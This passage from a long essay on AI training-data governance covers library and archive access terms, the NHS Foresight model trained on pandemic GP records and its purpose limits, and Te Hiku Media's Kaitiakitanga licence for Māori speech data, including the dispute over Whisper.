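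Restrictions can also help keep material open, as at the KB, the national library of the Netherlands. Hansen first wrote that the KB had refused its collections to commercial developers while giving them to GPT-NL, a government-backed Dutch model. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, corrected him in a discussion that *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (Padilla, 2026) had started. The KB offers its public domain material to both. Publishers let it put copyrighted newspapers online for private use and research but not for AI training, and Claeyssens feared that breaches would endanger this agreement. The KB had signs that large companies had crawled part of the copyrighted material anyway. GPT-NL asked for access first and so got less than those companies seem to have taken. Hansen corrected his essay, but the episode supports his prediction that rules would mostly restrain people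 who follow them.

Hansen would prefer archives to copy Wikimedia Enterprise, through which the foundation behind Wikipedia sells fast, structured data feeds to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft while the encyclopedia stays free. Keller notes that this is itself conditional access, and would keep ordinary access open and attach conditions only to new bulk-download services, with published terms and free use for research bodies. Large companies would help cover the costs. This arrangement removes much of the incentive to close collections. It helps less with donors' wishes, because the nurse never agreed to reuse, as Wikipedia's writers do when they post.

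Padilla, a research librarian at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, found Hansen more persuasive overall but would keep exceptions for indigenous data and oral histories. That position seems about right, since Hansen also accepts restrictions based on the risks of particular material. The case for refusing a request is much stronger for a box of confidential interviews than for an entire digital repository.

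Consistency is a harder problem for the signatories, because libraries fight publishers who use contracts to stop researchers from mining texts. The Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026) reported on 30 October that ARL and the American Library Association had joined a brief supporting fair use in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The statement leaves each library free to make such arguments. The two positions do not conflict in law, since a right to train on a copy does not oblige an archive to supply one. But publishers could say the same about their databases. The archives' best answer is that donors entrusted material to them on stated terms, though this works only where such terms exist.

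### Records that are already public

The protocol assumes that a company has to ask an archive for its records. Early in 2026 the US National Archives quietly put online millions of images of Nazi Party membership cards, which the US Army had seized in 1945. In April the German newspaper Die Zeit launched a database, built with AI, that lets people search the cards by name. Metaarchivist, in *Provenance Without Context*, uses the case to test the protocol and finds several gaps. No archivist had a chance to negotiate with the newspaper, because the images were already public. The cards also had no donor whose wishes anyone could respect, and the people with the most at stake were those named on the cards and their families.

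The case also shows a weakness in the preference for retrieval. Die Zeit's tool preserves provenance fairly well because it links each result to an image of the card, but retrieval may be worse than training for a person named in a record. A general model trained on the nurse's transcript might never mention her colleague, while a good search tool would take his neighbour to the minute of the recording where she describes his drinking. Search results can also mislead. The newspaper has not published details of how it read the handwriting, and a card can reflect coercion or a clerical mistake that a search result doesn't show.

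Germany's federal archives restrict access to the original cards because data protection periods still apply to some of them. Archives elsewhere have also favoured supervised access to sensitive material. In the discussion Padilla started, Ingrid Mason described a card catalogue at the National Museum of Australia that contains very sensitive information about First Nations people. She expected its data would never reach a technology company.

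### Since the summer

European libraries have been slower to settle on a position. On 1 July, CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026) asked each of Europe's national libraries how it publishes and governs large text collections, in preparation for a white paper.

Oxford, which had already received money from OpenAI, adopted a policy on 29 September in which the Bodleian Libraries (2026) call themselves "custodians of information and cultural heritage" and promise to put the integrity and provenance of their collections first. They will balance openness against the expectations of authors and depositors, and may use technical or contractual measures against automated copying. The policy sets out principles but, unlike the Virginia protocol, no detailed procedures, so a depositor can expect Oxford to weigh her interests but can't tell how it would answer a particular developer.

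### What the developer would owe

Suppose the nurse's university agrees to give a developer its oral histories. The nurse's agreement is with the university, so the developer would have an archivist's duties only if it accepted them in its contract with the university. The university could enforce that contract, but the nurse would probably have to persuade it to act, as UK Biobank's volunteers did.

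The developer would preserve provenance by keeping the archive's identifiers and conditions attached to each transcript throughout cleaning. It would also record which transcripts it used to train each model, so the university could tell the nurse which models were trained on her interview. The developer would need a retrieval-based system to give sourced answers about the hospital.

If she later closed the interview, the developer would remove it from its search indexes and leave it out of its next training run. It would have few good options for a model already in use, beyond retiring it sooner or trying unlearning. To keep its use of the collection reversible, the developer therefore has to act before training. It could train a separate, narrow model on the collection, which it could delete without losing its main product, and keep the collection out of any model whose weights it planned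 to publish.

The duty of wide access would also apply to the developer. If it paid for the scanning, it would give the university good copies and claim no exclusive rights, so that a historian with no budget could use the collection as soon as the company could. Jo and Gebru would add professional data curators, who would record what they rejected and why, and could appeal to an outside body if their employer told them to lower their standards.

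These arrangements still don't cover the interview that the crawler copied. According to Lo's toolkit, archive staff cannot stop researchers from uploading publicly available material to outside AI tools. They have little more power over a crawler. Hansen describes how librarians at the University of North Carolina tried blocking crawlers, slowing them down and testing visitors' browsers, but the crawlers disguised themselves and switched to home internet addresses. A developer that took custody seriously would at least have its crawler identify itself and obey the archive's instructions, and would check a collection's terms before training on it.

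## The NHS Foresight model and the limits of a stated purpose

During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's family doctors handed over patient records on written terms, much as a donor gives letters to an archive under a deed of gift that sets out how they may be used. Researchers later used the records, along with hospital data, to train Foresight, an AI model that forecasts almost every kind of illness. In 2025 the doctors' professional bodies said they had not known about the project, and NHS England, which held the data, paused it.

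### A model of medical histories

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built Foresight. It learns in much the same way as a language model, with medical events in place of words. A patient's record becomes a sequence, such as a vaccination, a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital admission. As with words, training lowers a penalty based on the probability *p* that the model gave each actual event, added up over the whole history:

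penalty = −Σₜ log *p*(event *t* | events before *t*)

Predicting either a hip replacement or a COVID-19 admission more accurately lowers the penalty in training, so the model learns about both.

One way to forecast with a model like this is to generate, say, 1,000 possible continuations of a patient's history. If 80 of them contain a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8%. Anyone with the same continuations could count strokes or dementia diagnoses instead. The research team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), describe a model that can predict the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary.

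*Foresight* (2022) introduced the first version, which used records from two London NHS trusts and an American hospital's critical care units. The national version uses far more data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The team's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events, possibly because it describes a different extract of the data. ZME Science reports that the model is based on Meta's language model Llama 2 and was trained on eight national datasets.

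All of this took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved researchers analyse de-identified records without removing them. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power, but according to NHS England they could not see the data, the model or its outputs.

The researchers hoped to identify groups of high-risk patients early enough to help them, and to give health planners better forecasts. In the launch announcement, NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the lead researcher Chris Tomlinson argued that a model meant to benefit all patients, with all conditions, must include all of them in its training data. That is a good reason to use the whole population's records, but it is more awkward when some of those records come with a promise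 to use them only for COVID-19.

### The terms of the pandemic data

Early in the pandemic, so many organisations wanted data from family doctors (GPs) that practices struggled to respond. On 15 April 2020 the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed a single national collection. NHS England (2026) explains in a notice to patients that the health secretary ordered the collection under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, which obliged practices to supply the data. NHS England still collects the data every month.

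Patients were not asked for consent. They could keep their GP records out of the collection by registering an objection with their practice, and NHS England agreed to respect these objections although the law did not require it to. The national data opt-out, a separate scheme that lets people refuse some uses of their records in research and planning, did not apply to the collection and generally does not apply to COVID-19 uses of the data.

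The records include diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations. The notice permits a long list of COVID-19 purposes, including tracing people at risk, finding out how the pandemic directly or indirectly affected people's access to care, and "research and planning in relation to COVID-19". NHS England promises to consult the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data. Two advisory groups, one made up of representatives of the profession, also consider requests for individual people's records.

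This arrangement is close to what a custodian would owe, because it has a stated purpose and NHS England has to ask outsiders. But patients had little part in it. A minister set the purpose, and doctors were to check how NHS England applied it.

### The doctors' objection

In May 2025, the month the project was announced, the joint IT committee of the BMA and RCGP wrote to NHS England to question whether it was lawful. The committee said it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. David Wrigley of the BMA told the doctors' magazine Pulse that the BMA had not known anyone was training an AI model on the pandemic data. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the college, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

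The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause while its own data protection officer carried out a review. Its spokesperson said that strict governance and controls kept patients' data secure.

The researchers had said in their announcement that they got access through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), after "rigorous approval processes" involving members of the public. They also described the model as "currently restricted to Covid-related research" and added that they were exploring how to widen its scope. So both sides accepted that there was a limit, but they disagreed about whether the right people had approved the project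 and whether it had stayed within that limit.

### How a purpose limit works

The GDPR, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires a controller to have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects personal data. It may later use the data for something else, as long as the new purpose is not incompatible with the old one. To judge this, the controller must consider at least five factors:

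- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive kinds such as health records
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

The law gives no weights to these factors, so two careful lawyers can reach different answers.

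Under the GDPR, further use of data for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if researchers apply proper safeguards, and in particular use no more personal data than they need. UK law does not extend this rule to research likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, or to research, other than approved medical research, meant to support decisions about particular individuals.

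The scope of the allowance has been disputed. On a generous reading, researchers with proper safeguards can skip the five factors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in 2020 that the allowance is not a general authorisation to reuse data for research and that each case must be examined on its merits.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts the generous reading. It keeps the five factors but adds a list of uses that automatically count as compatible, including properly safeguarded research, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. Scientific research now means any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, although public health studies must be in the public interest. The Act is stricter where a controller originally relied on consent, because the controller will usually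 have to ask people again before a new use. It also lets people consent to an area of research when the specific studies can't yet be identified. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, after the pause, so the older rules apply to Foresight's training.

To use data lawfully for a compatible purpose, the controller still needs a legal basis and has to be open with people about what it is doing. Doctors and health bodies owe patients a separate duty of confidence.

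### Applying the test to Foresight

Purpose limits protect only personal data, so it matters whether de-identified records still count as personal. At the launch, a minister called the data "anonymised". The campaign group medConfidential disputed this in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), citing the regulator's own guidance that pseudonymised data is still personal. The complaint gives the example of a mother of three whose name has been removed from the record, but whose children's dates of birth remain, linked to every diagnosis she has had. Foresight's records span about 1,900 days. Three births at least 300 days apart could fall on more than 300 million different sets of dates in that time, so very few women who had three babies in those years would share all three dates with anyone else.

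The next step is to identify the original purpose. GPs wrote the records to treat their patients, but the researchers used a copy that NHS England had collected for COVID-19. If Foresight was a COVID-19 project, the purpose never changed and the question of compatibility doesn't arise.

Foresight can reasonably be defended as COVID-19 research. In August 2026 the research team posted a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the preprint's description of testing the model on "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". The pandemic delayed operations and cancer diagnoses, and infection can damage the heart, so a study of indirect effects has to cover much more than the infection itself. But by that reasoning, hardly any illness since 2020 would fall outside the purpose. The launch announcement also promised predictions of heart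 attacks and new diagnoses to help shift the health service towards prevention, which sounds like a general project that happened to start with pandemic data.

If building a general forecasting model was a new purpose, it was still fairly closely linked to the old one, since both involve research on the health of the same population by people working with the NHS. Nobody used the pilot to make treatment decisions, so it had few direct consequences for patients. The safeguards were stronger than in most research, with coded records, approved users and a closed platform.

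The context counts heavily against this use of the data. NHS England collected the data in an emergency, under a legal order, and told patients it was for COVID-19. Many patients who had used the national opt-out would have found that it didn't apply. Health records are also among the most sensitive kinds of data, and patients who hear that an AI model was trained on theirs may tell their doctors less. Security measures don't address these problems, because someone can break a promise about purpose even if no records leak.

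Given the research allowance, the case for Foresight is probably stronger than the case against it. The best remaining objection is that the team may have used more data than it needed. Tomlinson would answer that smaller datasets leave out minorities and people with rare diseases. The team could test this by training one version on a tenth of the population and another on everyone, then comparing their forecasts of COVID-19 outcomes. If the larger version did no better for any group, using the other 50 million or so records would be hard to justify.

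Foresight probably passes the compatibility test. But the Directions were narrower than the test, because they covered only COVID-19 purposes, not closely related ones. NHS England had also agreed to consult the doctors. A trustee who must spend a fund on one hospital can't justify giving the money to another on the grounds that both treat the sick. The GDPR would allow much reuse that a custodian's terms prohibit, and the doctors' objection to Foresight was mostly about the terms.

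### The complaint, the regulator and the preprint

medConfidential filed its complaint in July 2025. It alleges that HDR UK ran Foresight under an umbrella project on heart disease and COVID-19 that NHS England had approved in 2020. The profession's advisory group discussed the umbrella project in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight only began in 2023, and medConfidential could find no mention of it in the minutes of either advisory group. It says a board at HDR UK approved new projects instead, although NHS England's public register described the umbrella agreement as allowing no sub-licensing.

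The complaint cites minutes from NHS England's data advisory group, which confirm that by 5 June 2025 NHS England had decided to suspend Foresight and, separately, to end the arrangement that let HDR UK approve projects. A week later, the group considered the projects waiting for approval and did not support most of them. This evidence is more persuasive than the complaint's comparison of HDR UK's conduct to a pandemic procurement scandal. medConfidential accepts that the model stayed inside the secure environment and that the researchers could have done the project safely through the agreed process.

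Less is public about what the ICO concluded. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and that the ICO withheld part of it. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The group says the ICO also found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. If this account is right, the ICO's findings broadly fit the distinction between passing the GDPR's test and keeping to the terms.

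According to the preprint passage quoted by medConfidential, before the pause the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had run early evaluations, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) questions the basis for the claims of success at the launch. The criticism is partly fair. The announcement mostly said what the model "could" do, but NHS England's case study says that it "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and nobody outside the environment had seen results that would support that claim.

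medConfidential also treats the preprint as proof that HDR UK controlled access, because it tells people who want the data to write to an HDR UK address. That is weak evidence, since an organisation that merely coordinated applications would give out an address too. The group reports that the project was still on hold after the preprint appeared.

Meanwhile, the government's plans to widen the use of the pandemic data emerged in November 2025, and new directions were in force by February 2026. NHS England may now share a patient's pandemic data with an approved health study if she has given explicit consent to it. If she lacks capacity, a relative or someone else can advise that she would wish to take part. medConfidential calls this tearing up a promise, though it is hard to see what a patient loses if she has agreed to a study. The change would not cover Foresight, because 57 million people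 have not agreed to take part in it. But it shows how weakly the stated purpose is protected, since one minister limited the data to COVID-19 and another could lift that limit without asking everybody whose records were included.

### One model, many purposes

The team's slides and poster suggest using Foresight for preventive care, forecasting demand on hospitals and simulating clinical trials. A conventional study of heart attacks after COVID-19 produces findings on that subject, whereas training Foresight produced a tool that could help with all these tasks, whatever its builders first intended to use it for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of AI in research, describes a similar problem with consent and calls it particularly difficult to say whether permission for one project covers a general scientific model with unforeseen uses.

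A purpose limit could apply when researchers train the model and again each time someone uses it. Whether the law requires the second check depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If Foresight has memorised patients' histories, every use of it may involve processing their data, and the purpose limit continues to apply. If it hasn't, the limit on the training data may not cover the model, even though the model would not exist without that data. A model that protects privacy well could therefore have fewer legal restrictions on its purpose.

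A custodian could close this gap by setting terms for the model as well as the records. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends building such obligations into a system's permissions and enforcing them during analysis and training, instead of leaving them in policy documents. Foresight's software could allow forecasts only for an approved list of outcomes and log every request. Someone would still have to decide whether stroke belongs on the list, so it would be better to settle what counts as an indirect effect of COVID-19 before training starts.

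The researchers could also have trained a narrower model that read a patient's whole history but was scored during training only on its predictions of agreed COVID-19 outcomes. Such a model would be much less useful for simulating trials of dementia drugs. It might also be worse at its own task, because learning to predict everything may improve a model's COVID-19 predictions too. NHS England could have required the researchers to test this before allowing the broader version.

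### Keeping the weights inside

According to NHS England, Foresight's weights stay in the secure environment along with the data, and nothing leaves without oversight. This is a substantial protection because NHS England can lock or delete the model if a review goes against the project, which would be impossible if copies had spread to hospitals and companies. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models trained on brain data, treats the choice between open weights, remote access and controlled access as a form of governance, and recommends that developers justify it in a way others can review.

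It also suits the current state of the science. In a comment through the Science Media Centre, one expert said that building powerful generative health models that protect privacy is an unsolved problem, and that such models should be kept "under strict NHS control". Such controls must include checks on whatever researchers export, as UK Biobank learned.

Keeping Foresight's weights in a secure environment is good safekeeping and makes a purpose limit easier to enforce, but it does not control what approved researchers use the model for. A researcher could use Foresight there to forecast something unrelated to COVID-19 without any record leaving the environment. Secure storage also cannot undo a use of the data that was outside the terms to begin with. NHS England would still need to set the purpose limit and check requests against it.

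The arrangement also becomes harder to maintain if the model turns out to be useful, because doctors can't act on forecasts that never leave a research platform. medConfidential would release findings but keep the model on the platform. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped some COVID-19 patients, a result doctors could understand, question and use. This approach works well for general findings, but less well for a model whose main attraction is a separate forecast for each patient. Researchers might get some of the benefit by using Foresight to design a simple risk formula with a few dozen numbers, which a reviewer could inspect before release. Alternatively, hospitals could send patients' histories to the platform and receive forecasts back, but somebody would have to approve bringing in more data for a further purpose.

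### When the developer writes the purpose

Doctors could challenge Foresight because someone other than the researchers had written down what the data was for. They could point to the Directions and to NHS England's promise to consult them, and NHS England stopped the work within weeks. A crawler's operator starts with no such document. The 2025 Act makes clear that, in the UK, whether a later use is compatible depends on the purpose for which the controller itself collected the data. The nurse gave her interview for the sake of history, but the developer copied it to train AI, so the developer's later uses have to be compatible with training AI.

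The developer can't make that purpose as vague as it likes. In its 2024 work on generative AI, the ICO said that developing a model and building an application on it are different purposes, and that a developer has to be specific about each. The developer also needs a legal basis for copying the interview. But none of this binds it to what the nurse or her university wanted the interview for, because a purpose limit on crawled data holds the developer only to the purpose it stated itself.

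## Te Hiku Media and the guardianship of Māori language data

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes). It built speech recognition software for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings that Māori speakers had made with the broadcaster. Some of those speakers became developers of the software and wrote the licence terms themselves. The licence describes Te Hiku as the guardian of the data rather than its owner.

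### What kaitiakitanga means

Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), an article on the broadcaster's history and principles, takes its account of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, from the scholar Merata Kawharu. *Tiaki* means to care for, guard or watch over, and a *kaitiaki* is someone who does so. Many New Zealanders associate the idea with conservation because of a 1991 statute on natural resources. In Kawharu's account, guardians inherit their rights and responsibilities from ancestors who were connected with a place. They have to look after that place and their relationship with those ancestors and with the gods.

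Māori call their language a taonga, or treasure, and New Zealand law recognises it as one. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over taonga, and that Māori increasingly count data among them. The technologist Amber Craig went further at a summit reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), describing data as a living taonga with its own life force, ancestry and sacredness, which people should steward rather than own.

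A kaitiaki has to follow tikanga, the customs of the community, and should also keep recordings in use, whereas an owner may lock them away or erase them. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes protect their knowledge so closely that it stops reaching their own people.

The English trust is closer to kaitiakitanga, since a trustee also holds property for others, including people not yet born. But a private trust is usually meant to end with somebody getting the property. If all the beneficiaries are adults and agree, they can normally end the trust and divide the property, and English law limits how far ahead such trusts can reach, generally to 125 years. No generation of Māori speakers could divide up the language like this, because each receives it from the last and has a duty to pass it on to the next.

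Kaitiakitanga also differs from a trust in how it treats the dead. A trustee must follow the terms set by whoever created the trust, but can't hold property for people who have already died. Under kaitiakitanga, the guardian still has obligations to an elder on an old tape who has since died. The nearest English equivalent is probably a charitable trust, which can last indefinitely, and Te Hiku has trustees who represent the five tribes.

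### Three hundred hours in ten days

Te Hiku began as a radio station in December 1990 and kept recordings of its programmes, including interviews with elders who were native speakers of Māori. It also taped community meetings. It put material online on its own platform because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North. Staff started transcribing interviews by hand but found it laborious, and in 2018 Te Hiku won government funding to train computers to do it.

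Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with transcripts. The archive had plenty of speech but few transcripts, so Te Hiku needed many short, labelled recordings. Its chief technologist, Keoni Mahelona, first explained machine learning to gatherings of elders and got their agreement, according to an account quoted by Tanglao (2025) in *Gramsci's Nightmare*. Te Hiku then ran a competition between traditional canoe racing teams to collect recordings through an app.

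In ten days, 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of Māori in 200,000 snippets, an average of about seven minutes per person and five seconds per snippet. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also reports over 300 hours, and says Te Hiku had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* puts the archive at only around 1,000 hours.

*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* attributes Te Hiku's success in gathering data to the trust it had built as a broadcaster. This is a practical argument for custodianship, since people may give a guardian they know recordings that a crawler would never find. Te Hiku also tried to keep the data under its own control by buying a powerful computer at half price and putting it in Kaitaia, according to 1619 Education's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*. Uploading the recordings to Google's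 services would have given Google the right to make derivative works from them.

### Accuracy, and a model Te Hiku held back

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Te Hiku's speech recognition error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and it moved to a newer type of model. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, measured this on a set of Māori sentences that Te Hiku compiled for the purpose. Journalists more often quote an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. The 92% may come from a later model on the same test, but that is a guess. Te Hiku does not openly release its Māori data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test or compare other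 software on it.

Leoni and colleagues' team at Te Hiku once refused to release a model that had improved on this measure. They had been trying to stop the software losing words when a second person started speaking. The new model did better, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it was misspelling words in the local dialect. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

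An average score can hide a fault like this. If a new model recovers fifty missing words but splits ten others in two, it makes thirty fewer errors overall, even when each split counts as two errors (one wrong word and one added word). A developer that looked only at the score would have released the model. Te Hiku held it back because it no longer represented the speech of the five tribes Te Hiku answers to. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write the "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. The new data fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further.

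### What the Kaitiakitanga licence requires

Te Hiku has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga License for its data and tools. The versions share an introduction that explains what a kaitiaki is and why Te Hiku does not open everything to the public, but their terms depend on the tool.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other software use its models. Under the license, Te Hiku remains guardian of the tools, while whoever submits data remains guardian of that data and decides by their own customs whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. A tribe could therefore have its elders' interviews transcribed without giving up control of them.

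Anyone who wants access must have intentions that fit Māori customs and values. The terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, are more specific about what Te Hiku itself may do. The app processes recordings on the user's own device, and Te Hiku receives them only if the user chooses to share them. Sharing makes Te Hiku the kaitiaki of the recordings and the user's scores. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models, for Māori-led pronunciation research, and to revive, preserve and promote the language.

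According to Kukutai, the API licence prohibits uses including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a binding agreement to respect these limits. The Spinoff reports that the licence also prohibits discrimination.

The ban on building collections applies to Māori users too. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a violation. A tribe that transcribed its own tapes with the tool would remain their guardian, but on a plain reading would need Te Hiku's permission to train a model on the transcripts. This gives Te Hiku considerable power over other guardians, though the rule has a good reason, since without it a company could run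 scraped audio through the tool and train a rival model on the results.

*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* promises that any gains from the data will return to their source and be reinvested in Te Hiku's mission to keep the region's language alive. This resembles the rule on profits in Keech. Speakers benefit mainly through better language tools, and Te Hiku decides which tools to build.

Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress and reserves the right to change it. Others need Te Hiku's approval to reuse the licence text, unlike a Creative Commons licence, which anyone may adopt. A New Zealand government lab has permission to use it as the default for cultural content. The lab embeds the terms in its images, reports and videos so that they don't get lost, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The nurse's university could likewise embed the terms for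 her transcript in the transcript itself.

Te Hiku found it hard to decide to license its data, because a licence normally comes from an owner and ownership was not traditionally a Māori concept. It does not regard the data as property, but it uses property law to protect it. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*, a note on a talk about the project, explains that the alternative to licensing was to risk a corporation taking the data.

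### The CARE principles and collective claims

Much of the licence puts into practice the CARE principles for indigenous data, which an international network of indigenous researchers published in 2019. Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all of those and still do nothing for the people it came from. CARE adds four requirements:

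- **Collective benefit:** indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, for example through better services or their own innovations.
- **Authority to control:** they should be able to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge, and to get the data they need to govern themselves.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should be able to show how it supports self-determination, and should help communities build their own skills.
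- **Ethics:** indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the data's life, including in future uses that nobody planned at the start.

The principles have no enforcement body. They also call for collective privacy rights, which most privacy law does not offer. Kukutai points out that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise such rights.

Individual consent can leave out the community's interest even when every speaker gives it freely. Suppose a company had paid each of the 2,500 speakers for their seven minutes. Each would have agreed to the use of their own voice, but the company would have a model of a language that also belongs to everyone who said no and to children who have yet to learn it. An interviewee in The Spinoff's article calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, since many people share the knowledge of a family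 or tribe. The town in the nurse's interview has a weaker version of this claim, because its residents share a history but have no customs for deciding who may tell it.

### The argument over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the audio included 1,381 hours of Māori. That was about 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's competition had collected.

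In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that a single model for many languages was a breakthrough, but objected to how OpenAI had obtained its indigenous data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked who gave OpenAI access to the data, and who gave it the right to build something from them and release the result openly. OpenAI published the model's weights, so it cannot recall them.

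OpenAI could reply that the audio was already on the web and that Māori speakers can use Whisper for free. Chandran accepts that such technology can help revive languages. Some Māori experts are less worried about the language itself. Taiuru (2025), in *AI and data governance*, notes that Māori is an official language and "can’t be stolen or colonised".

OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings of particular people, and it is reasonable to ask whether they or their communities agreed. Taiuru's point would be a strong objection if Te Hiku instead claimed the right to decide who may speak or learn Māori. Releasing the tool for free reduces the harm but doesn't show that anyone consented. Te Hiku's economic worry is that companies will take data from communities without paying and then sell those communities services built on it.

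Poor quality was once an easier argument against scraping Māori data. In 2024 Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, called it unacceptable that technology companies still lagged in Māori pronunciation, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024). Chatbots now write standard Māori fluently, so the case against scraping rests more on consent and control, although the quality argument still partly holds for dialects.

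### A synthetic voice for three iwi

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng have built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Google paid for part of the work. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes an unsolicited email, which Keegan at first suspected was a hoax, followed by a substantial gift with no restrictions. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech’s values* (2026), reposted from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, confirms that Google took no ownership stake.

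The speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, is a translator and teacher who agreed to the project and was paid. Eng trained the model on 7 hours and 45 minutes of her speech, far less than the hundreds of hours usually recommended. He first converted the text into symbols for sounds, which helped because the software didn't have to learn Māori spelling from scratch. The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, tried to tell it from recordings of her, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

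Keegan explains that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but to the collective from a Māori perspective, because she received it from her ancestors and has to protect it for her grandchildren. He wants Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, to become its guardians, and in May 2026 he was still discussing this with them. A New Zealand company had donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the guardians will presumably have to fund these themselves.

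The arrangement also leaves open who would decide if Katipa later wanted to withdraw her voice or license it to an advertiser. Her rights as an individual could then conflict with the duties of the iwi as guardians. It would be better to settle this in those discussions before releasing the model, since a synthetic voice can be made to say things its speaker never agreed to.

In July 2026 Google launched a Maps voice that pronounces Māori place names properly (Te Ao Māori News, *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps*, 2026). According to Rainsford's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, the Māori Language Commission, a government body, is the first kaitiaki (guardian) of the project's word list, and a wider group of custodians is due to follow. Guardianship of a word list is much narrower than what Keegan wants for the Waikato voice, where the iwi would also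 control the model.

### Whether the licence would hold up

No court appears to have ruled on the Kaitiakitanga licence. It should bind people who sign an agreement to use Te Hiku's tools, but crawler operators sign no such agreement. Te Hiku probably has copyright in many of its recordings and could enforce it against people who have signed nothing. But copyright does not cover the language itself, and it expires before a guardian's duties to future generations end.

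A judge might also find "consistent with tikanga" too vague to enforce. New Zealand judges are getting more used to questions about tikanga, since their Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that it has a place in the development of the common law. A court in California would have far less guidance. Kukutai concludes that, without stronger laws, the best defence against misuse may be Māori communities themselves.

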